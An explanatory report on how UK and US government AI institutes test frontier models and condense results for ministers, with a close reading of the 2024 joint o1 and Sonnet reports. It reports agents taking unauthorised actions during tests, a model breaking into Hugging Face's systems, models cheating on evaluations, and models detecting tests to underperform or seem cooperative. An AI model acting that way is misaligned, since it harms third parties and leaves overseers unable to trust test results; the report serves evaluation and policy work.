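# Turning pre-deployment AI test results into advice for ministers and other agencies

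## Government AI institutes and the people they advise

Several governments run public institutes that test advanced AI models and report the results to the rest of government. Two of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from the leading developers, often before public release. The results matter to ministers, prime ministers, and agencies that defend computer networks or prepare for epidemics. Few of these readers have time for a long technical document, so officials have to choose which findings to include in a page or two of advice.

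### The two institutes

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, Rishi Sunak, prime minister in 2023, recalled hearing from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security. According to the OECD, AISI built directly on the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, later explaining that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

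The AI Security Institute was first called the AI Safety Institute. A note on its *Fourth progress report* dates the change to 14 February 2025. The OECD describes the renaming as widening the institute's mandate beyond safety to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses. The testing itself probably changed less, since the progress report records tests on cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems as early as April 2024.

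AISI spent its first years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also describes a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI in the same part of government. The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, at least on paper.

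The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Its brief is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The centre's web page now uses a third name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI remains the more useful name for anyone reading the centre's evaluations, because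 it stopped publishing them before this change.

The AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It also had no permanent director at that point. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence of how the arrangement works in practice. The halt in publication is better established, and members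 of Congress had begun asking about it in August. CAISI has continued to issue guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift" (how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it), on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

### What the institutes test, and on what terms

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it to the public. The developer gives the institute access to the model. NIST explained in a May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators then set it tasks, record how it performs and discuss the results with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that simulates attacks on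 AI systems, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

The tests fall into a few broad areas:

- Cyber tests measure how far a model can help with, or carry out, an attack on computer systems. One AISI exercise consists of a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.
- Biology and chemistry tests measure whether a model gives real help to somebody trying to make a weapon.
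- Autonomy tests look at what a model can do without a person directing it, including AI research, copying itself and evading attempts to control it.
- Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a developer's protections. Davies's team needed about six hours to coax hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT.

AISI also studies whether chatbots can sway people's opinions and whether models behave as their makers intend. CAISI's public account of its work is narrower and focuses mostly on national security. Both institutes also test models after release. When a developer has no agreement with them, they have little choice but to wait until its model is released. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone can download and examine it.

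Neither AISI nor CAISI licenses models, so they can report what they find but cannot block a release the way a drug regulator can block a medicine. Developers have given them access through voluntary agreements. In an October 2025 answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, called AISI's testing a "voluntary collaboration" with developers and said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. The White House finalised a wider voluntary framework for testing in August 2026 but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

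The institutes depend on voluntary access, which limits what they can know. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their most advanced models, so they judge a model largely from how it behaves in tests.

### Should UK testing rest on law?

British ministers have given different answers about putting AI testing into law. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, received a written question about making pre-deployment tests compulsory. She replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ten days later another member of Parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark stressed that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a financial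 regulator, for example, would supervise a bank's use of AI, and nobody would have to approve the underlying model.

A year later there was still no such law. Narayan, by then AI minister, defended the voluntary system before a parliamentary committee on 8 July 2026. He pointed out that AISI was already getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. His argument is reasonable within limits. If the most important developers are cooperating, a legal duty adds little in the short run and might make them less forthcoming about anything the law does not mention.

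Events in the weeks after that hearing made the argument harder to defend. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In AISI's own tests later that month, agents (models that can act on a computer by themselves) took unauthorised actions, some of which involved real people and systems. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) linked these events to the pressure for a statutory scheme. Narayan's position in August, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*, was that the government would consider compulsory testing if existing mechanisms failed to provide adequate safeguards, but what would count as failure remained undecided.

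In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged AISI highly effective in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but warned that its access to unreleased models was under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. A day later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work and identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that any action will follow when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

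The committee treats access to models and the power to restrict or halt deployment as separate gaps, and Parliament could close one without the other. A law on access alone would ensure that models could be tested, but a minister who received an alarming result would still have to persuade the developer to act on it. Any law would also have limited reach, because most of the advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, which the committee describes as outside UK jurisdiction. It would also have to specify what is to be tested because, as eWEEK noted, testing a model by itself is different from testing an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection.

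### Who reads the advice

For now, test results in Britain take effect through people who can act on them in ways other than refusing a licence. The most obvious is the technology or AI minister, who might press a developer to fix a weak safeguard before launch. Repeated findings of weak safeguards might lead to a bill.

A prime minister settles questions that cross departments, usually including funding. A finding that models can now attack networks much faster could affect whether the government funds better defences for hospitals and power companies ahead of other spending. The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, sent on 29 November 2026, is a rare published example of advice to a prime minister.

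Cyber agencies need more specific advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has to decide whether, and how urgently, to warn industry about a new capability. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An agency that knows what today's closed models can do could use the more recent gap to estimate how long companies have before anyone can download a similar capability.

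Health and defence departments read test results with their own decisions in mind. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published work on whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from a published description. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems to, and a health department might prefer to spend its money on detecting outbreaks. A defence department could use cyber or autonomy results to decide which threats to prepare for, or whether to use a model itself. Evidence that results have informed such decisions is hard to find, because most advice of this kind stays private.

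Developers also get the results so that they can fix their models, and ministers have promised to share AISI's research with allied governments. In September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

### The documents

The technical report is a long document that gives the fullest account of a test, including its methods, results, error bars and limits. The public summary is a short web post that accompanies the report and gives selected findings.

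Inside government, UK officials inform a minister or ask for a decision in a short written paper called a submission. Officials can also explain a finding in an oral briefing, where the minister can question them, but this may leave little or no written record. Findings or judgements that the institute passes to another part of government are called interagency advice. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the NCSC and defence science agencies among the bodies that work closely with AISI. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who give regular feedback on evaluations.

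Each time a result is shortened, its caveats become harder to keep. Some fit easily into a sentence. In a one-line description of a study on filtering the training data of biological models, AISI called the method effective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning that someone might be able to undo its effect with further training. Other caveats need more explanation. Across 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 of the runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capability, so the counts do not apply directly to ordinary customers' use.

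A technical report has space for all of this and for the reasons behind each choice. A minister reading a single page wants to know whether the models are dangerous and whether the government should act. The 19 actions do not settle either question, so an official has to make a judgement that goes beyond the measurements and show, in a few lines, how far beyond them it goes.

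## What a pre-deployment test shows and what it leaves uncertain

In a May 2026 blog post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate was for AISI's own testing set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and tasks similar to the ones AISI had used. An official short of space might write that the model can do a quarter of an hour of an expert hacker's work, but that leaves out the success rate and all three conditions.

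Judging danger from a score like this involves seven kinds of uncertainty. They skew the result in different directions, which matters because a minister would plan differently for a figure that is probably too low than for one that is only imprecise.

### Sampling

Any test uses a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have produced a different average. The standard error measures how far the average might move:

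standard error = standard deviation of the task scores ÷ √(number of tasks)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a short formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

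The confidence interval around a test score can be wide. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 71 AISI hacking puzzles. If a model tried each puzzle once and solved about 60% of them, the standard error would be nearly 6 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 71%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many puzzles.

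Sampling error makes a result imprecise without biasing it. A minister who isn't told about it is likely to read a small gap between two models as a ranking, and perhaps to press the wrong company. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for comparing test results, re-analyses a public leaderboard of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

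The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but test writers often produce them in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. When Miller allowed for this in a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Llewellyn and Gray argue more broadly in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that the usual metrics often misstate both performance and uncertainty, because evaluators have too few results and treat related prompts as independent.

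Evaluators also have to choose what the average represents. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by CAISI and a sister laboratory, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The simple formula gives valid intervals for the larger set but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. Ministers presumably care about the larger set, since real attacks will involve tasks that are not in AISI's tests.

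*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), presents a statistical model for test data that come in layers, with repeated attempts inside tasks and tasks inside subject areas. The model estimates all the layers together and gives a range of plausible values for each. According to AISI's accompanying blog post, simple tests on averages can overstate or understate ability, especially when the cost of running agents keeps samples small. AISI uses related methods to check automated graders, which are models that mark other models' answers.

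AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a newer tool that keeps running a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or has settled. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for.

AISI's published cyber trends now include much of this information. For the May estimates, AISI resampled its tasks and runs 1,000 times to draw uncertainty bands around each model's result. It disclosed that the estimates for long tasks depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks. It also left out one model at a time to check whether the trend depended on any single model. The length of tasks that models could complete still doubled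 every 4.1 to 5.0 months, compared with a central estimate of 4.7 months.

None of this helps with an error that affects every task in the same way. If the evaluators set the model up badly, adding more tasks will make the result more precise but won't correct the error.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. Evaluators might give the model a command line, tell it to break the problem into parts, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop and feeds the results back to it. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute would.

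A weak test set-up makes the result too low, and a score is usually closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. A pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model would solve with further engineering, as AISI pointed out in its work on transcripts (the records of what an agent did during a test). Software bugs can also stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do.

Evaluators have little time before a release, which makes it harder to draw out a model's best performance. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, set out three levels of testing. The lightest took a few days and gave low confidence that evaluators had seen the model at its best, while the most thorough could take several weeks. A minister who assumes the score shows the most the model can do will be unprepared when a criminal group spends months on the same model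 and gets more out of it.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high if evaluators tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for scoring. AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### Compute

Evaluators normally cap the computing power an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that this cap has a large effect on test results. The paper measures the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

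The token cap also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing. Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so a low cap leads testers to underestimate newer models more. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million, which would make the doubling time more than a third shorter.

A low token cap affects the longest tasks most, because the compute an agent needs rises with the time a person would need. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so states are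 not the only ones who could afford it.

The 14-hour estimate is rougher than the 2-hour one. The longest task in AISI's set in May ran to 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends past anything the models attempted. The gains from a larger token budget also vary by subject. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, while raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on one software engineering test. On a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's blog post gives a gain of roughly 25% on software tasks, but that comparison starts from 1 million tokens, where there was more room to improve.

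If performance is still rising when a test reaches its token cap, the score is too low. A minister who sees only the low-budget figure will underestimate what models can do today and may expect more time to prepare than there is. Comparing a new model's result at 50 million tokens with an older model's at 2.5 million overstates progress between years, because part of the apparent gain comes from the bigger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets, and AISI now tests at several budgets and reports how performance changes between them.

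### The version tested

Developers often keep working on a model while outsiders test it, so later tests can give different results. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the same model) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

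The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with ten attempts each. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had done so before. Anyone who had told a minister in April that the model could not complete Cooling Tower would have had to correct that advice within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

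A test result can understate or overstate what the released model can do if the tested version was different. The result is too low if the developer later improves the model. It may be too high, as a guide to what customers can do, if evaluators tested the model with its filters off, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) did in July 2026. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar to the final product, but it said that how to define "similar" was an open question. A minister who isn't told which version was tested, and whether its filters were on, could reassure the public based on a version that has since changed, or warn them about abilities that the released product will mostly block.

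### Test tasks and real attacks

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and lacked security tools that are often present in real networks. Models also weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. From the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

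Success on these test networks probably overstates how well an AI would do against a well-run bank. A minister who isn't told this might tell Parliament that AI can now take over any company's network. The minister might also spend money in the wrong place, because the result supports spending on basic security at organisations that have neglected it.

Failed attempts need the same careful interpretation. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. In the April failure, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial systems and offers little reassurance about power stations.

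Cheating is a separate threat to validity, and it makes scores too high. An agent may search the internet for the solution or attack the scoring software instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. It accepts that its methods may work less well as models improve.

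When the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR was estimating the length of software task at which the model would succeed half the time. With cheating counted as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours (METR, 2026). With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours. R&D World reported a third estimate, which discarded the attempts that involved cheating, of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. An official who reported only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval would convey the sampling error but omit the much larger uncertainty about how to score the test.

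### Evaluation awareness

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and O’Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some may then underperform or act more cooperatively than usual. Developers now report signs of this awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises a recent card for giving little indication of how much it changes behaviour. Tests are therefore likely to understate a model's dangerous abilities or overstate how well it behaves, and a minister who is unaware of this will assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in use.

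### From capability to risk

Even a test with none of these problems would measure what a model can do, whereas a minister needs to know how much harm is likely. A very simple way to estimate the yearly harm from cyberattacks is to multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. A capability test provides evidence only about the chance of success, and only against targets like those in the test. A new model that tripled that chance would triple the expected harm only if the number of attempts and the damage from each success stayed the same.

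A model that does well in hacking tests may not lead to more attacks or greater damage once it is released. The number of attempts depends on who can get hold of the model, what they want, and whether its safeguards stop them. The damage depends on things like whether a hospital has working backups. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. AISI wrote in 2024 that without detailed risk modelling "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks", and that such modelling often needs highly sensitive information about attackers. Intelligence agencies are therefore more likely than testers to have some of the missing facts.

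Treating capability as risk can make the estimate of harm too high or too low. It will be too high if few attackers have access or if defences are good, and too low if the country has many neglected networks that even a mediocre attacker could enter. A minister who makes this mistake may give the most money to the threat with the most striking test score, when it might be better spent on routine software updates.

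The same difficulty arose in public arguments about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that some sceptics thought the alarm exaggerated because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is reasonable evidence that such a capability does not bring immediate disaster, but poor evidence that the capability is small, because safeguards, good defences or slow uptake by criminals would each explain it too.

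### When a test finds nothing

"No dangerous capability found" means that a particular version of a model, with a particular set-up and budget, did not succeed at certain tasks in a certain number of attempts. "Not dangerous" is a broader claim that also covers later versions, better-equipped users, larger budgets and untested tasks. It also covers harm from a model that acts without authorisation, which a test of hacking skill may not pick up at all.

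Even for the exact tasks in the test, repeated failure does not show that a model cannot do them. If a model fails ten independent attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the usual 95% standard. After 100 failures the limit falls to about 3%, but someone who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 a run, the attempts would cost around $1,000.

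A positive finding is easier to interpret. If the evaluators have ruled out cheating, one success shows that the model can do the task, even if it fails in later attempts. Negative findings are also useful, particularly when a well-equipped model with a large budget comes nowhere near succeeding and its performance has stopped improving. But AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and the 2026 findings on compute and cheating give little reason to revise that judgement. An accurate summary for a minister in April 2026 would have been that Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower within 100 million tokens, and that it got stuck before showing what it could do to industrial equipment.

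## How the 2024 joint US–UK test reports were shortened for the public

In late 2024 the American and British institutes, then called US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. For each model they published a technical report and a public summary, so readers can compare what they told specialists with what they told the public. Such pairs are unusual. UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that it often kept the results private, citing security and intellectual property.

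The two models are far behind the best current models. Most of AISI's cyber tasks in 2024 needed the skills of a technical non-expert or of an apprentice with one to three years' experience. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a multi-step simulated attack from start to finish. The 2024 scores therefore do not indicate current risks, but officials still face the problem of shortening such results.

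### How the institutes ran the tests

AISI's access to unreleased models began with a promise that Rishi Sunak obtained from the leading companies in 2023. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused. The officials settled for testing on the companies' own computers, and the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. US AISI signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies could still refuse testing, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, less than two years after the joint Sonnet report.

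US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. Their 47-page technical report on Sonnet describes how staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set and wrote up their findings.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their agents and ran the full set of tests, but some problems remained, so they made further repairs and ran all the tests again.

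US AISI relied on public benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology, and MLAgentBench tests whether an agent can improve a machine-learning model. UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, as well as tasks in software engineering and general reasoning. Both institutes also attacked Sonnet's safeguards, but the o1 report has no section on safeguards.

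The developers saw the initial findings before release, about two to four weeks earlier than the public at the least. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed 13 days later, on 18 December. OpenAI's own safety document for o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but not the results.

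### Which caveats reached the summaries

The two public summaries, both by US AISI and UK AISI, are *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table compares them with the technical reports. "Weakened" means that the summary keeps part of a caveat but gives less information than the original.

| Caveat in the technical report | Sonnet summary | o1 summary |
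|---|---|---|
| Results do not indicate whether the model is safe or appropriate for release | Dropped, apart from a narrower warning about the safeguard tests | Dropped |
| Findings are preliminary | Kept | Kept |
| Testing time was limited, so users will probably get more out of the model | Weakened: mentions limited time but not its likely effect | Weakened in the same way |
| Standard errors for individual scores | Weakened to one sentence about margins of error | Weakened to the same sentence |
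| Sonnet's lead in machine learning was not statistically significant | Dropped | Does not apply |
| The tests cannot reliably compare models | Weakened | Weakened, with an overall comparison added |
| The agents may have suited some models better than others | Dropped | Dropped |
| Testing cost far less than human work would have, so scores may be too low | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cyber scores count one success in ten attempts as a pass | Dropped | Dropped |
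| Few tasks at apprentice level (14 for Sonnet, 13 for o1) | Dropped | Dropped |
| The tested version had trouble using tools | Does not apply | Kept |
| The tested version lacked some of the protections planned for release | Does not apply | Dropped |
| AISI had data problems in its software and reasoning tests | Dropped | Does not apply |
| AISI is not publishing its biology findings | Kept | Kept |

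The most serious omission from both summaries is the disclaimer about release. In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The closest equivalent is in the safeguards part of the Sonnet summary, where US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that those results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". The o1 summary has no safeguards part and no similar warning. In October 2024, a month before the first joint report, AISI had written that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone, and most of the scores in the summaries came from such tests.

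The caveat about comparing models changed meaning between the o1 technical report and its summary. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and was included only to aid scientific interpretation. In the summary, they wrote that the comparisons were intended only to assess o1's "relative capability improvements". They then concluded that, overall, o1 was largely on par with the reference models (the older models they had tested alongside it), except for additional capabilities in cryptography puzzles. That conclusion is a fair reading of the scores, but it is also the sentence a busy official would be most likely to copy, and it makes the sort of comparison that the two institutes had warned against in the technical report.

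The summaries also do not explain which way the limited testing time probably skewed the results. In the technical reports, the institutes expected users to discover techniques that would improve the models' performance, which implies that the scores were too low. AISI added that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities. Both summaries reduced this to a remark that more time and resources "could expand the scope of findings", so a reader could not tell whether the models were likely to be more or less capable than they looked. The omission matters more for o1 than for Sonnet, because o1 was still solving new puzzles later in its allowance, after the other models had begun to level off. When US AISI counted only the puzzles that Sonnet had solved within 50 of its 100 allowed messages, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

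The o1 summary kept one technical caveat almost word for word. It states that the tested version had trouble calling tools and that a version better suited to using them might score higher. The trouble with tools probably had a large effect on at least one score. On AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time and Sonnet 67%. The per-task results in the o1 technical report show that the 50% is a plain average over seven groups of tasks. In one group, Bugged Tools, the model has to work with external tools that may be faulty, and there o1 scored 24% and Sonnet 72%. That group alone accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between the two models. o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 73% on the same group, which suggests that the problem lay in the version of o1 that OpenAI had supplied.

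In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI disclosed that the tested model lacked the full set of mitigations planned for release, then described the tool problems. They kept the rest of the passage in the summary but left out the sentence about mitigations. A minister would have had reason to want both caveats, since customers were due to receive a better-protected model.

The summaries cut error bars more than anything else. The technical reports give standard errors for many individual scores, while each summary has one sentence saying that "smaller differences" may fall within the margins of error. That sentence is accurate, but readers can't tell what counts as small. The Sonnet summary gives the model 57% on the machine-learning tasks and the best reference model 48%. That nine-point gap doesn't look small, but in the technical report US AISI and UK AISI wrote that there was "no statistically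 significant improvement" over the earlier Sonnet.

The score's meaning also became less clear. On the original scale, 0% is an unimproved machine-learning model and 100% is the best improvement by humans. The Sonnet summary gives this scale but calls the result "57% improvement", so a hurried reader could think Sonnet had made other models 57% better.

The shortened versions tended to keep caveats about the whole exercise in some form, apart from the disclaimer about release, but usually dropped caveats about a particular number. Lack of space doesn't fully explain this, because "in at least one of ten attempts" is only seven words long. The published documents don't show who made the cuts, or whether anyone considered each one separately.

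### What the cyber scores can support

According to the Sonnet summary, the model solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 hacking puzzles (13) and the best reference model solved 35% (14). Each score has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, by the formula for pass-or-fail tasks, so a one-puzzle difference is no evidence that either model is better. US AISI and UK AISI had acknowledged in the technical report that the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

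The order of the models also depends on the scoring rule. Each model tried each puzzle ten times, and the headline score counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once. This rule is reasonable, because an attacker who can easily check whether an attack worked could keep trying. Averaging over all attempts instead puts Sonnet first with 26.5%, ahead of o1-preview with 25.8% and the earlier Sonnet with 25.3%. Readers of the summary could not have known this, because the institutes didn't mention the ten attempts there. They gave AISI's software scores in the same style, although those were average success rates.

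The o1 result looks more substantial. o1 solved 45% of the puzzles, or 18, against 35%, or 14, for the best reference models. The technical report gives standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points for the two scores. If the two results came from separate sets of puzzles, the uncertainty in the gap would be:

standard error of the difference = √(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points

The gap of 10 points is smaller than one standard error, so on this calculation chance could easily explain it.

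But the models attempted the same 40 puzzles, and comparing them puzzle by puzzle uses more of the information. Puzzles that both models solved, or that both failed, cannot show which is better. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved every puzzle that any reference model solved. Its lead over the best of them therefore rests on four puzzles, all of which went in o1's favour. If the two models were equally good, each of those four would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability that all four would favour the same model, whichever one it was, is:

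p = 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125

Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant. With no puzzles counting against it, o1 would have needed a lead of at least six to reach that level, since a lead of five gives 0.0625. The result is some evidence that o1 is better at this kind of puzzle, but four puzzles are too few to establish it.

Three of the four were the cryptography puzzles that only o1 solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. Every other model failed the first puzzle ten times, so o1's result there is strong evidence that it could do something on that puzzle that the others could not, but much weaker evidence of a general skill. Of Cybench's 15 cryptography puzzles, o1 solved six and no reference model solved more than three. An official who read only about "additional capabilities" in cryptography might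 also take this to mean breaking the encryption that protects banks, when the evidence was a few competition puzzles.

The task counts are even smaller in AISI's tests. In the Sonnet summary, the model solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks and the best reference model solved 29%. According to the technical report, there were only 14 such tasks, so Sonnet solved five and the reference model four. With so few tasks, the standard error on Sonnet's score is about 13 percentage points. The summary gives the total of 47 challenges but not the 14 used to calculate these percentages, so a reader would naturally assume that the models differed by more than one task.

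### Why the scores changed within a month

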